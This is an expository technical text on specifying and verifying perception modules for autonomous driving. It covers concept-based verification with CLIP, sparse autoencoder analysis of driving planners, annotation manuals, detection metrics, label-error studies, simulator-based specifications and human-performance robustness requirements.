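A characterizer needs new labelled images for each property. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by taking the meaning of words from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They tested their method on ResNet18, an image classifier, using RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs of trucks, cars, planes, ships and six kinds of animals.

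They write specifications in a small language called Con-spec, with this grammar:

E ::= >(x, con₁, con₂) | predict(x, c) | ¬E | E ∧ E | E ∨ E

Here x is an image, con₁ and con₂ are concepts, and c is a class. The first form is the strength predicate, which is true if con₁ is more strongly present in the image than con₂. The second is true if the classifier's answer is c. The remaining forms are "not", "and" and "or", from which one can build "if … then". A typical specification is

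predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

which means that whenever the classifier answers "truck", wheels should be more strongly present than ears. The strength predicate only compares two concepts, so it can be true of a photograph that shows neither.

The concepts are 18 attributes that people had already labelled in RIVAL10. Mangal and colleagues count an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70 percent of the class's training images have it. For trucks, the relevant attributes are wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall. Pairing each of these six with each of the 12 irrelevant attributes gives 72 predicates for trucks, and the ten classes together give 522. In other applications, experts could write the predicates directly.

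The next step is to measure how strongly a concept is present. CLIP turns both images and captions into vectors of 512 numbers, and its training makes the vectors of a matching image and caption point in similar directions. For each concept, Mangal and colleagues average the vectors of many captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to obtain a direction q. The strength of the concept in an image with vector v is the cosine of the angle between them:

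cos(v, q) = v·q / (‖v‖ ‖q‖)

This measures strength in CLIP's features, but the check concerns ResNet18, whose features have no captions. Mangal and colleagues therefore fit an affine map, Mh + d, that estimates CLIP's features v from ResNet18's features h. They choose the matrix M and the vector d to minimise the average of ‖Mh + d − v‖² over the training images. On test images, the map accounts for 78.6 percent of the variance in CLIP's features (R² = 0.786). ResNet18 classifies 96.73 percent of the test images correctly. CLIP classifies 98.79 percent correctly by choosing the class whose captions fit best.

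Finally, a solver looks for a counterexample, a feature vector h that meets four conditions:

1. Every feature lies within chosen limits: lᵢ ≤ hᵢ ≤ uᵢ.
2. The classifier answers "truck": score_truck(h) ≥ score_k(h) for every other class k.
3. The mapped vector is z = Mh + d.
4. Ears are stronger than wheels: z·q_ears / ‖q_ears‖ > z·q_wheels / ‖q_wheels‖ + ε.

The cosine would normally make the fourth condition nonlinear, but the length of z appears on both sides and cancels out. ResNet18 computes its class scores from h in a single linear layer, so the second condition is linear too. Standard software solves such a problem in seconds. If no solution exists with ε set to zero, the specification holds within the limits. Otherwise, the solver finds the largest possible ε, which measures how badly the specification can fail.

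### Verification results for trucks and cars

Mangal and colleagues checked only predicates that held for more than 95 percent of the training images. They tried three ways of setting the limits of the boxes. The first and widest box covers the features of all images that ResNet18 classifies as trucks. The second covers only the correctly classified ones. The third method groups images that activate similar patterns of neurons and draws a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

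Violations shrank as the boxes became tighter. In the widest truck box, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > colored-eyes" could fail badly. Only two truck boxes and one car box satisfied every specification. Each had equal upper and lower limits and so contained a single valid input, which means that a proof for the box amounts to evaluating the specifications on one image.

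Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to noise in the boxes. A box limits each of the 512 features separately, so it includes combinations that no photograph would produce, a problem Cheng and colleagues also had with their motorway data. CLIP itself did no better as the classifier. The solver found counterexamples to every specification, even in a box extending only a quarter of a standard deviation from the average features of a class.

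### When the map repeats the network's mistake

Even a proof for a large region would depend on the accuracy of the concept map. ResNet18 classifies one test photograph of a plane as a ship, while CLIP classifies it correctly. When CLIP's classifier receives the mapped ResNet18 features instead of CLIP's own, it also classifies the photograph as a ship. Mangal and colleagues treat this as evidence of imperfect alignment, since they call an alignment faithful only if the mapped features equal CLIP's own for every image.

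But a checker wants to know what ResNet18 represents, and that may be a ship. If its early layers have lost whatever distinguishes this plane from a ship, a map that still produced "plane" would hide the error. The map may therefore have accurately conveyed the network's mistake. It may instead have distorted features that still represented a plane, and one photograph is not enough to tell which.

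A follow-up by most of the same researchers, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), adopts the first reading and uses such disagreements to locate faults. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. For 61 of these 145, the mapped features gave a different class from CLIP's own, and the team attributed the error to the encoder, the layers that compute the features. For the other 84, the mapped features gave the right class, so the team attributed the error to the final layer.

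They tested this by deliberately damaging the network. After they randomised some weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the final layer. After they damaged the final layer, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the final layer. This supports the idea that the map passes on the network's errors. The method did less well when they damaged only one block of the encoder, still attributing 3,064 errors to the final layer and 1,183 to the encoder.

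The map could also mislead by recognising trucks from ResNet's features and then producing CLIP's typical truck vector, which is close to "wheels". The strength of "wheels" would then be high for every truck, even one whose wheels are out of view, and "predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears" would show little more than that images classified as trucks have features typical of trucks. Mangal and colleagues validated the map by counting how often the predicates held for each class, which cannot detect this problem. A better test would compare trucks with and without visible wheels, using the labels that RIVAL10 already has for each image.

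CLIP also has to be reliable on the images in question. Hu and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 14.8 percent when the brightness changed, so a map to this version of CLIP would be a poor guide to how a camera network performs at night.

### Concepts inside driving planners

Captions and probes only find concepts that somebody thought to name. Motzkus and Bernhard instead extracted concepts first and named them afterwards. They studied GTRS and iPad, two end-to-end driving networks that score many candidate paths and choose the best. For each path, they took the features just before the scoring stage and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a model that rebuilds a feature vector from a small number of learned directions:

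h ≈ Ds, with s = E(h)

The columns of D are the directions, and the entries of s are their weights. Training minimises ‖h − DE(h)‖² while keeping only the k largest entries of s and setting the rest to zero. The version chosen for GTRS has 256 entries, or units, with k = 64, and preserves 99.5 percent of the variance in the features.

Motzkus and Bernhard named the units by looking at the scenes that activated each one most, grouping units that were active in similar scenes, and mapping which pixels contributed to each unit's activation. Several units responded to a vehicle ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. Some units have no clear meaning, and the pixel maps can be misleading, for example when a unit encodes the weather or the layout of the whole scene.

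They then measured how much each unit affects each of GTRS's scores, such as collision avoidance or progress, by replacing the unit's value with its average over the dataset and recording how much the score changed. Because this is slow, they first used gradients to estimate which units were worth testing.

The vehicle-ahead units influenced every score, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute the effect of one of them, unit 58, to a learned correlation, because a close vehicle in front often means the car is approaching a junction or a light. A planner that relies on this correlation might misjudge a red light on an empty road. However, the unit's name comes from the scenes that activate it most. If many of those scenes also contain traffic lights, the unit may partly represent the lights themselves. Comparing scenes that have only a vehicle or only a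 light would help distinguish these explanations.

Other results were easier to interpret. The same group of units had more influence on the collision scores for paths likely to hit the vehicle ahead, as one would hope. In iPad, removing the rear camera's image did not change the units' activity, so a checker who sees a car approaching in that image can't assume that the plan accounts for it.

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to improve GTRS by setting three units to zero in every scene. They chose unit 177 because it had a negative influence on several scores, and units 59 and 71 because they were influential and closely correlated with it. They evaluated the paths GTRS selected on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Higher values are better in every row.

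| Measure | All units active | Three units set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping enough time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

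The edited planner drove more cautiously and made less progress. Its overall score also beat the 0.524 of the original network without an autoencoder. So the units affect driving, but the experiment doesn't show that the planner dropped a mistaken concept. Motzkus and Bernhard name no concept for unit 177, and they report no comparison with deleting three random units. That comparison would matter because the autoencoder itself changes the score. A larger autoencoder, with 1,024 units and none deleted, reached 0.552.

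The experiment also does not test the suspected traffic-light shortcut, because unit 58 stayed active and the traffic-light score was already too close to its maximum to improve much. A direct test would use scenes with a red light and compare the planner's choices with and without a vehicle in front.

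## Labelled examples as the specification

Cheng and colleagues trained their bend characterizer to recognize right-hand bends using images that people had labelled. Most developers use labelled images more directly. They collect a test set, pay people to record the correct output for every frame, and count how often the module's output matches. On those frames, the reference labels take the place of T(x), the correct output for input x.

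An annotation manual tells annotators what to record. *Annotation Instructions*, documentation from the labelling-software company Kognic, calls an annotation instruction "a specification of what you want to be annotated". The manual relies on annotators to recognise a person, rather than supplying the missing rule for getting from pixels to "pedestrian". It settles the cases in which sensible annotators would disagree.

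### What an annotation manual has to decide

CAM2's *Image Labeling Guidelines*, a general manual for labelling photographs, tells annotators to label objects in posters if they are photorealistic, but not if they are cartoons. This rule may be sensible for sorting photographs, but in a driving dataset it would count a detector as wrong for ignoring a life-size photograph of a woman on the side of a bus. A detector trained on such labels might make the car brake for the photograph. The manual also requires labels for objects in mirrors but treats a reflection on glass as something that hides the object behind it. A cyclist reflected in a shop window would therefore get no label, although the reflection may be the first sign that a real cyclist is approaching.

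A person pushing a bicycle is harder to classify. Waymo's public dataset has separate segmentation labels for pedestrians, cyclists and bicycles, so annotators must decide whether this is a cyclist or a pedestrian beside a bicycle. The choice matters because the software may use the class to predict a road user's path, as it did in the Uber crash, where the woman was pushing a bicycle. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, lists the relation between a pedestrian and a bicycle as something annotators can record, which would avoid forcing the pair into one class.

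A dataset can label objects that are almost entirely hidden and record how visible they are. The public driving dataset nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes from two cities, and according to *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) its boxes cover 23 classes and carry attributes such as visibility, activity and pose. nuScenes defines visibility as the fraction of an object's pixels that is visible across six cameras, and sorts it into four bins, the lowest of which runs from 0 to 40 percent. A pedestrian who is 90 percent hidden can therefore keep her label, with a note that she is hard to see. But a pedestrian who is 65 percent hidden falls in the same bin, so a tester can't use the bins to excuse a miss in one case and count it in the other.

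Some labelling decisions concern how boxes are drawn. *Writing labeling guidelines for autonomy and multi-sensor use cases*, a guide from the labelling company Segments.ai, recommends setting a maximum distance, in centimetres, between the edge of a 3D box and the nearest lidar point, and deciding how to label groups whose members are hard to tell apart. Kognic gives the example of a rule that boxes around cars should leave out the side mirrors. A detector can match every label drawn under that rule and still report cars as narrower than they are, so a planner steering through a narrow gap has to allow for the mirrors' width.

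### Overlap, precision and recall

A detector's box almost never matches the reference box exactly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes A and B share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose the reference box for a pedestrian runs from 100 to 200 pixels horizontally and from 100 to 300 vertically. The detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels further right and 20 pixels lower, so it runs from 120 to 220 and from 120 to 320. The shared area is 80 × 180 = 14,400 pixels. Each box covers 20,000, so together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 14,400 = 25,600, and the IoU is 14,400 / 25,600 ≈ 0.56.

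If the tester requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the detector's box counts as a correct detection of the pedestrian. If the tester requires 0.7, the same box counts as two errors, a false positive (a detection that matches no object) and a missed pedestrian.

The measure is also stricter for small objects. If the pedestrian were far away, with a box 25 pixels wide and 50 tall, the same 20-pixel shift would reduce the IoU to 0.06.

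After matching boxes to labels, the tester counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and missed objects, or false negatives (FN), and computes

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of detections that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Raising the confidence threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall.

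Average precision (AP) combines the results for all thresholds. The tester sorts the detections by confidence and recomputes precision and recall after each one. Suppose an image set contains four pedestrians and the detector returns four boxes:

| Confidence | Matches a pedestrian | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
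| 0.62 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

AP is the sum of the precision values, each multiplied by the increase in recall at that row. Here it is 0.25 × (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75) ≈ 0.60. The pedestrian the detector missed adds nothing to the sum. Benchmarks usually smooth the precision values first, which changes the result slightly, and then average AP over classes.

The evaluation rules of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, also average AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The shifted pedestrian box above would count as correct at two of these thresholds and wrong at the other eight. A single AP score therefore combines errors from missed objects and slightly misplaced boxes. Some testers also weight errors by their consequences, which AP does not measure.

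### How often the labels are wrong

All these scores are computed as if the reference labels were correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the labels in ten widely used test sets, six of them image sets. For each set, they used a trained model to flag improbable labels. They showed flagged items to five paid workers each, along with the original label and the model's alternative, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it. The workers rejected about half of the flagged labels. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels in a test set were wrong, ranging from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to about 10 percent for a collection of quick sketches.

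For ImageNet, a standard set of 50,000 labelled photographs, the method found 2,916 errors, or 5.8 percent. Experts then reviewed 1,000 of the labels that the model had not flagged, one from each class, and judged 16 percent of them wrong. This raises the estimated error rate for the whole set to nearly 20 percent. In more than half of these additional errors, two labels applied to the photograph, so whether they are errors depends on what a label is supposed to mean when an image shows two things. The experts spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with 5 for the paid workers, but they initially agreed on only 77 percent of the images and settled the rest by discussion.

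In driving data, unlabelled objects are the more serious problem. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, examined lidar recordings in which commercial labelling companies had drawn 3D boxes around road users. They found errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes of a public dataset from Lyft. A complete check of one 15-second scene from their own organisation found 24 unlabelled road users.

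Checking every scene so thoroughly is too expensive, so Kang and colleagues built a program, Fixy, that ranks the likely omissions. It runs a detector on the recording, links its boxes into tracks, and keeps the tracks that have no human label. It then scores each track by how normal its properties are, using distributions of box volume and speed learned from existing labels. If a track has two boxes with likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39 for their volumes and 0.21 for the speed between them, its score is

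(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 ≈ −1.17

A track with a higher score looks more like a real vehicle that the annotators overlooked. In the carefully checked scene, the ten highest-ranked tracks of each class included 18 of the 24 omissions. On the Lyft data, 69 percent of the top ten were real omissions, compared with 39 percent for a hand-written consistency rule whose results Kang and colleagues sorted by the detector's confidence. An internal audit had missed a motorcycle close to the car because other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second, but Fixy found it. Fixy cannot find a road user that both the annotators and the detector overlooked.

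### How the count depends on the manual

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger re-annotation of two driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two sets of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. Annotators first marked every possible object with a point, in three rounds, and were asked to include uncertain ones. Others then drew the boxes, and at least 11 people chose a class for each box. Their choices give each box a soft label, which is a probability for each class instead of a single answer.

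The number of labelled objects grew by 5 percent in Cityscapes, 9 percent in Pascal VOC, 40 percent in COCO and 60 percent in KITTI. Experts also reviewed samples of images to estimate how many visible objects each set of labels had missed:

| Dataset | Missing from the original labels | Missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
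| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The COCO figures are not quite consistent, since filling a 13 percent gap cannot add 40 percent more objects. Many of the additions are presumably individuals whom the original labels covered with a single group box.

The count for KITTI also needs care, because a label error rate means little without details of what was counted. KITTI's original labels mark some parts of the images as "don't care" regions, and Penquitt and colleagues labelled the objects there too, so many of the "missing" objects are ones the original annotators left out on purpose. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a class probability of at least 0.8, the number of missing labels fell from 22,710 to 961, or from 57.4 to 2.4 percent of the original total. Misplaced boxes then became the more common error, at 5.5 percent. An earlier study of KITTI's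 pedestrians by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), counted a pedestrian as overlooked only if the new box did not overlap any original box.

Replacing the labels changed the detectors' scores substantially. RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original KITTI labels, fell from an AP of 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description and was not trained specifically on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. This moved it from fourth of six detectors to first, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable across the four datasets. They suggest that training on the original labels biased detectors such as RT-DETR towards those labels. If so, a detector that ignores a small, distant car may have learned to do so from its training examples, and this would not count as a fault on the original test set.

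Having many annotators per object does not remove every bias, because annotators who saw a suggested class tended to accept it. For kitchen items in COCO, the suggestion raised the probability of the suggested class by 16.8 percentage points, which a statistical correction reduced to 7.2. KITTI showed little or no such effect, perhaps because cars and pedestrians are easier to tell apart than kitchen utensils. The share of clearly wrong classes was between 1 and 5 percent in both the old and new labels, with no significant difference, so re-annotation mainly improved coverage.

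### When the module and the label disagree

A small calculation shows what label errors do to a test. Suppose there are 10,000 objects, and each has one of two possible classes. The detector gets 1 percent of them wrong, the labels get 3 percent wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. The expected counts are:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 9,603 | 297 |
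| Detector wrong | 97 | 3 |

The detector and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 297 + 97 = 394 times. The label is wrong in 297 of these cases, or 75 percent. A tester who trusts the labels would report an error rate of 3.94 percent, almost four times the true rate. Label errors also make the test less sensitive to improvements. A detector with twice as many errors would disagree with the labels 488 times, so halving its true error rate would lower the measured rate only from 4.88 to 3.94 percent.

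A seemingly simple remedy is for people to review the 394 disagreements and correct the labels where necessary. They find 97 of the detector's 100 errors and miss only the three where the detector and the label made the same mistake.

However, this depends on the errors being independent, and often they probably aren't. A pedestrian in dark clothes at the edge of a headlight beam is hard for both a detector and an annotator. Suppose 80 of the detector's 100 errors fall on objects whose labels are wrong too. The detector and the labels now disagree only 240 times, so the detector appears better than before, but a review of every disagreement finds just 20 of its errors, because the other 80 match the labels and look correct.

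A detector can also learn the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on these photographs when scored against the original labels but 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, moved from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at reproducing systematic labelling errors.

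The selection of photographs may explain part of this result. A photograph entered the comparison only if the workers accepted the alternative label from a model called ResNet-50. This favours networks that make similar predictions, presumably including ResNet-18. On the full test set, correcting the labels left the rankings largely unchanged.

Checkers can look for shared errors by reviewing a random sample of the agreements, as the experts did with the unflagged ImageNet labels. When they don't have time to review every disagreement, the order of review matters. Penquitt and colleagues compared ways to find label errors among the disagreements between a detector and the original labels. On KITTI, fewer than 2 percent of the detector's unmatched boxes pointed to a real label error. Keeping only the boxes above the best confidence cut-off raised this share to 57 percent and still found 62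 percent of the errors. Three specialised methods, which earlier studies had tested mainly on artificial label errors, did worse. Other programs find label faults with logical rules, for example that a car can't vanish for a single frame.

### How many examples a claim needs

Even perfect labels support only a limited claim, because the test set is finite. Suppose a detector has a true failure rate p and the tester tries it on n independent cases. The probability that it fails on none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p for which this probability is below 0.05. The largest rate that remains satisfies

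(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a detector finds all of 3,000 pedestrians, its miss rate is probably below 0.1 percent. It would have to find all of three million pedestrians to support a claim that it misses fewer than one in a million.

Here n counts only the cases in which the failure could have occurred. In a test on 997 patients, De Fauw and colleagues' retinal system never recommended observation alone for an urgent patient, but the bound on that error depends only on how many of those patients were urgent.

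The cases also have to be independent, and neighbouring video frames are not. Suppose a tester has 20 recordings, each showing one pedestrian for 15 seconds at ten frames per second, for a total of 3,000 frames. If the detector finds the pedestrian in every frame, the formula seems to put the miss rate below 0.1 percent. But the frames of one recording show the same person in the same clothes and light. If a detector either finds a given person in every frame or misses her in every frame, the tester has only 20 cases, and the true bound is about 14 percent.

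Human annotators come close to this all-or-nothing pattern. Kang and colleagues found many road users who had no label in any frame, but only one missing label in an otherwise labelled track. Detectors are less consistent and may lose an object for a few frames, as Apollo did, so the effective number of cases is between the number of tracks and the number of frames. That number is lower still if all the recordings come from a few streets or one week of weather. It is safest to count each recording, or even each day of driving, as one case.

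Label errors also limit what a perfect score can mean. If 3 percent of 10,000 labels are wrong, a detector that agrees with every label has made 300 mistakes. The 3/n bound is therefore valid only for labels that people have checked independently of the detector.

### Labels from a simulator

A simulator avoids labelling errors by starting with the correct answer and generating the image from it. A designer chooses the scene, for example a wet road with a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, and the program draws it, so no annotator has to recognise what the image shows.

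Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, turned this into a formal specification. Let S be the set of all scenes that the simulator can draw, each described by a list of parameters s, such as the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians. The simulator g turns s into an image g(s), and the perception module p tries to recover the parameters from the image. The module meets the specification if

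for every s in S: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖ measures the distance between two lists of parameters and ε is the tolerance. If the true pedestrian is 12.0 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the left, and the module reports 12.3 and 1.4, the error is √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.32 metres. This is acceptable with a tolerance of half a metre but not with one of 20 centimetres. Parameters that don't matter for driving, such as decorative details, can be left out of the comparison.

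The condition covers every scene in S, including those nobody has drawn. A solver can in principle prove it, whereas a test set only provides a statistical bound. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also separate perception from the reasoning that chooses an action, so a change in the traffic rules requires a new proof only for the reasoning.

Even with exact parameters, the designer still needs a manual. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a van might be 10 metres away in one scene and 15 in another. If the two images are identical, the module will give the same answer for both, and no answer is within 2 metres of both positions. No module can meet the condition if two scenes with the same image are more than 2ε apart. The designer therefore has to decide when a hidden pedestrian no longer counts, which nuScenes handles with its visibility bins.

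The experiment in the 2020 conference version, by Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, was very small. The simulator drew white one-pixel obstacles on black images of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels, and a network had to give an alarm if any obstacle was in the lower half. Solvers proved that the network never missed an obstacle there. The largest size had 19,650 possible inputs, and the network was trained on 500 of them. The fastest solver needed 0.04 seconds for the smallest size, 30 seconds for the middle one and 434 seconds for the largest. Three other solvers gave no answer for the largest size within an hour.

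The task did not need a learned specification, because "a white pixel in the lower half" defines an obstacle exactly. For a realistic simulator, the solver would also need a logical description of the program that draws the images. Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave that description to future work.

A proof about g(s) applies only to images that the simulator can produce. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say the result carries over to the road only if the images look sufficiently real and the scenes are sufficiently varied, but they do not measure either. On variety, they mention a crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A test designer might not think to include that combination in S.

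Realism may be the harder requirement, because a network can rely on details of texture that people hardly notice. A change of scanner caused errors in De Fauw and colleagues' system, even though both scanners produced real images of eyes. The difference between simulated and photographed streets could have a similar effect. A tester could measure this effect by rebuilding recorded scenes in the simulator and comparing the module's output on each pair of images. But someone has to identify what is in a recording to rebuild it, so the comparison again depends on human labels.

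## Requirements based on what people can still see

A labelled photograph tests a module only in the conditions it shows. But if a program adds artificial frost to a photograph of a pedestrian, the label "pedestrian" stays correct until the frost hides her. So testers can reuse one label for many altered copies, as long as they know how much frost hides the pedestrian.

In 2020, Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* that a change to an image should not affect a perception module if it doesn't affect what people recognise in the image. Each requirement specifies a transformation (such as adding noise), a range of strengths, and what should happen to each output. Adding noise should leave every output unchanged. Shifting the image should move an object's bounding box with the object, but leave the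 box's size and the object's class unchanged.

The first demonstration used a formula called VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio), rather than human participants, to estimate whether a person would notice the noise. On one street image, noise with a variance of 0.001, which the formula rated as invisible, made the detector YOLOv4 report a sign as a traffic light. It also made YOLOv4 find a car that it had missed in the original image. The second change is an improvement, but it also breaks the requirement because the list of detections should have stayed the same.

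The formula also classified noise with a variance of up to 0.067 as invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise that strong typically changes a pixel by about a quarter of that range, which people would surely notice.

### The visual change score and the two requirements

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu and colleagues measured the limits with real people. They first needed a scale for the size of a change. The strength setting of a transformation is a poor scale, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one. They therefore score the effect on the image:

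Δᵥ(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the visual information in x remains in x′, and it exceeds 1 when the alteration improves the image. VSNR is infinite when the change is invisible. A score of 0 therefore means no visible harm, and a score near 1 means that almost none of the visual information remains. In the paper's examples, a car photograph with altered brightness scores 0.507 and a blurred one 0.985.

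The two requirements use separate limits, t_c and t_p, for the largest visual change that people tolerate. For a classifier C and correct answers T(x), they are:

- Correctness-preservation: Pr[C(x′) = T(x) | Δᵥ ≤ t_c] ≥ Pr[C(x) = T(x)]. The classifier must be right at least as often on the altered images as on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: Pr[C(x′) = C(x) | Δᵥ ≤ t_p] ≥ Pr[C(x′) = C(x) | Δᵥ ≤ ε]. The classifier must keep its original answer at least as often across the whole tolerated range as it does under very small changes, those below ε.

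Only correctness-preservation needs reference labels. Prediction-preservation compares the classifier's answers with each other, so testers can apply it to unlabelled recordings.

### Measuring what people tolerate

To choose realistic transformations, Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision. Of 50 transformations in two software libraries, 45 matched a hazard on the list and 31 of those could vary continuously. The team tested eight, each representing a different hazard.

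About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose "car" or "not car". For each transformation, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet. Five people judged each image, giving 80,000 judgements in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The team also tested four of the transformations on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images.

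To find t_c, they sorted the pairs by visual change, divided them into intervals, and smoothed the results. A binomial test then located the point where human accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. They found t_p in the same way from how often the answers stayed the same. The limits for ImageNet were:

| Transformation | t_c (correctness) | t_p (prediction) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
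| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB (colour channels) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The paper's text gives the limits for brightness as 0.8 and 0.86, which doesn't match its table.

The difficulty at a given score depends on the transformation. People tolerated a visual change of 0.98 from blur but only 0.48 from colour jitter, so each transformation needs its own experiment. The limits also depend on the images. For frost, t_c was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10. Random 60 percent subsets of the ImageNet images gave statistically similar curves, so testers can reuse the limits for similar photographs, but probably not for a different camera.

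The low t_p for contrast needs careful interpretation because nobody judged both versions of a photograph. The human figure comes from comparing different people's answers, so it includes ordinary disagreement between them.

The limit also depends on the size of the experiment. If people are right about 95 percent of the originals, a test with 250 judgements in an interval detects a drop once their accuracy falls to about 92 percent. With only 25 judgements, accuracy has to fall to 84 percent. A smaller experiment therefore tends to set a higher limit, which makes the requirement stricter for the module even though people see no better.

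### Why all 13 classifiers failed

Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. On ImageNet, though, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point at most within the tolerated ranges. Several ImageNet classifiers slightly exceeded the prediction-preservation requirement, but not by enough to pass the statistical test. On CIFAR-10, the largest drop was eight points, for a classifier tested with altered contrast.

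That test is hard to pass. A classifier passes correctness-preservation if

d + 1.645 σ ≤ 0

where d is its estimated loss of accuracy and σ is the standard error of that estimate. A classifier that the alterations did not affect at all would have d = 0 and fail whenever σ is above zero. To pass, it has to do measurably better on the altered images than on the originals.

For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, d was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061. Its accuracy on the original images was 99.53 percent, so with the same σ it would have needed more than 100 percent on the noisy images to pass. The calculation also treats the two accuracies as independent, although each altered image comes from one of the originals. Comparing the network's answers on each original and its altered version would usually reduce σ. A more practical test would also allow a drop of a size fixed in advance, such as 0.5 percentage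 points.

### A useless module can pass

Both requirements compare a module with itself, so neither ensures that it is accurate. In the paper's brightness example, ResNet50 classifies one of three original images and a third of the altered copies correctly, so it satisfies correctness-preservation with an accuracy of only 33 percent. It fails prediction-preservation there because it keeps all three of its answers under the smallest changes but only five of six under all the changes.

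A classifier that labels every image "not a car" satisfies both definitions, because its output never changes and altering an image doesn't change whether that output is right.

The specification therefore also needs a minimum accuracy on unaltered images, stated separately for each class. A pedestrian detector might have to find 99 percent of pedestrians and stay below a set rate of false alarms. Together, these conditions rule out detectors that never report a pedestrian or always report one. Checking them requires reference labels, so prediction-preservation does not remove the need for a labelled test set.

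A consistency test can, however, extend an accuracy measurement to altered images. If a module's accuracy on the original images is a, and it keeps its answer on a fraction p of the altered copies, its accuracy on the copies is at least a + p − 1. With a = 0.98 and p = 0.95, that minimum is 0.93. Testers can measure a on labelled images and p on a larger unlabelled set, provided both sets represent the same conditions.

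Average accuracy can also hide new errors. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in clear images. With frost, it misses ten of those but finds the ten it had missed before. Its accuracy is unchanged, so it satisfies correctness-preservation, but a car that drives into frosty conditions would stop detecting ten people. Prediction-preservation can expose this because 20 of the 100 answers changed. A stricter rule would require the module to stay correct on every image it originally got right, or on a stated share of them.

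### Newer models and longer looks

Later studies mostly compare models with people directly instead of applying the two requirements. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 14 transformations with 7,718 participants in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. Participants again saw each image for 200 milliseconds, but chose among 16 categories. The networks tested included CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels.

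For each level of visual change v, let h(v) be human accuracy and m(v) the model's accuracy. Shen and colleagues define a human-relative score:

HMRI = 1 − ∫ max(0, h(v) − m(v)) dv / ∫ h(v) dv

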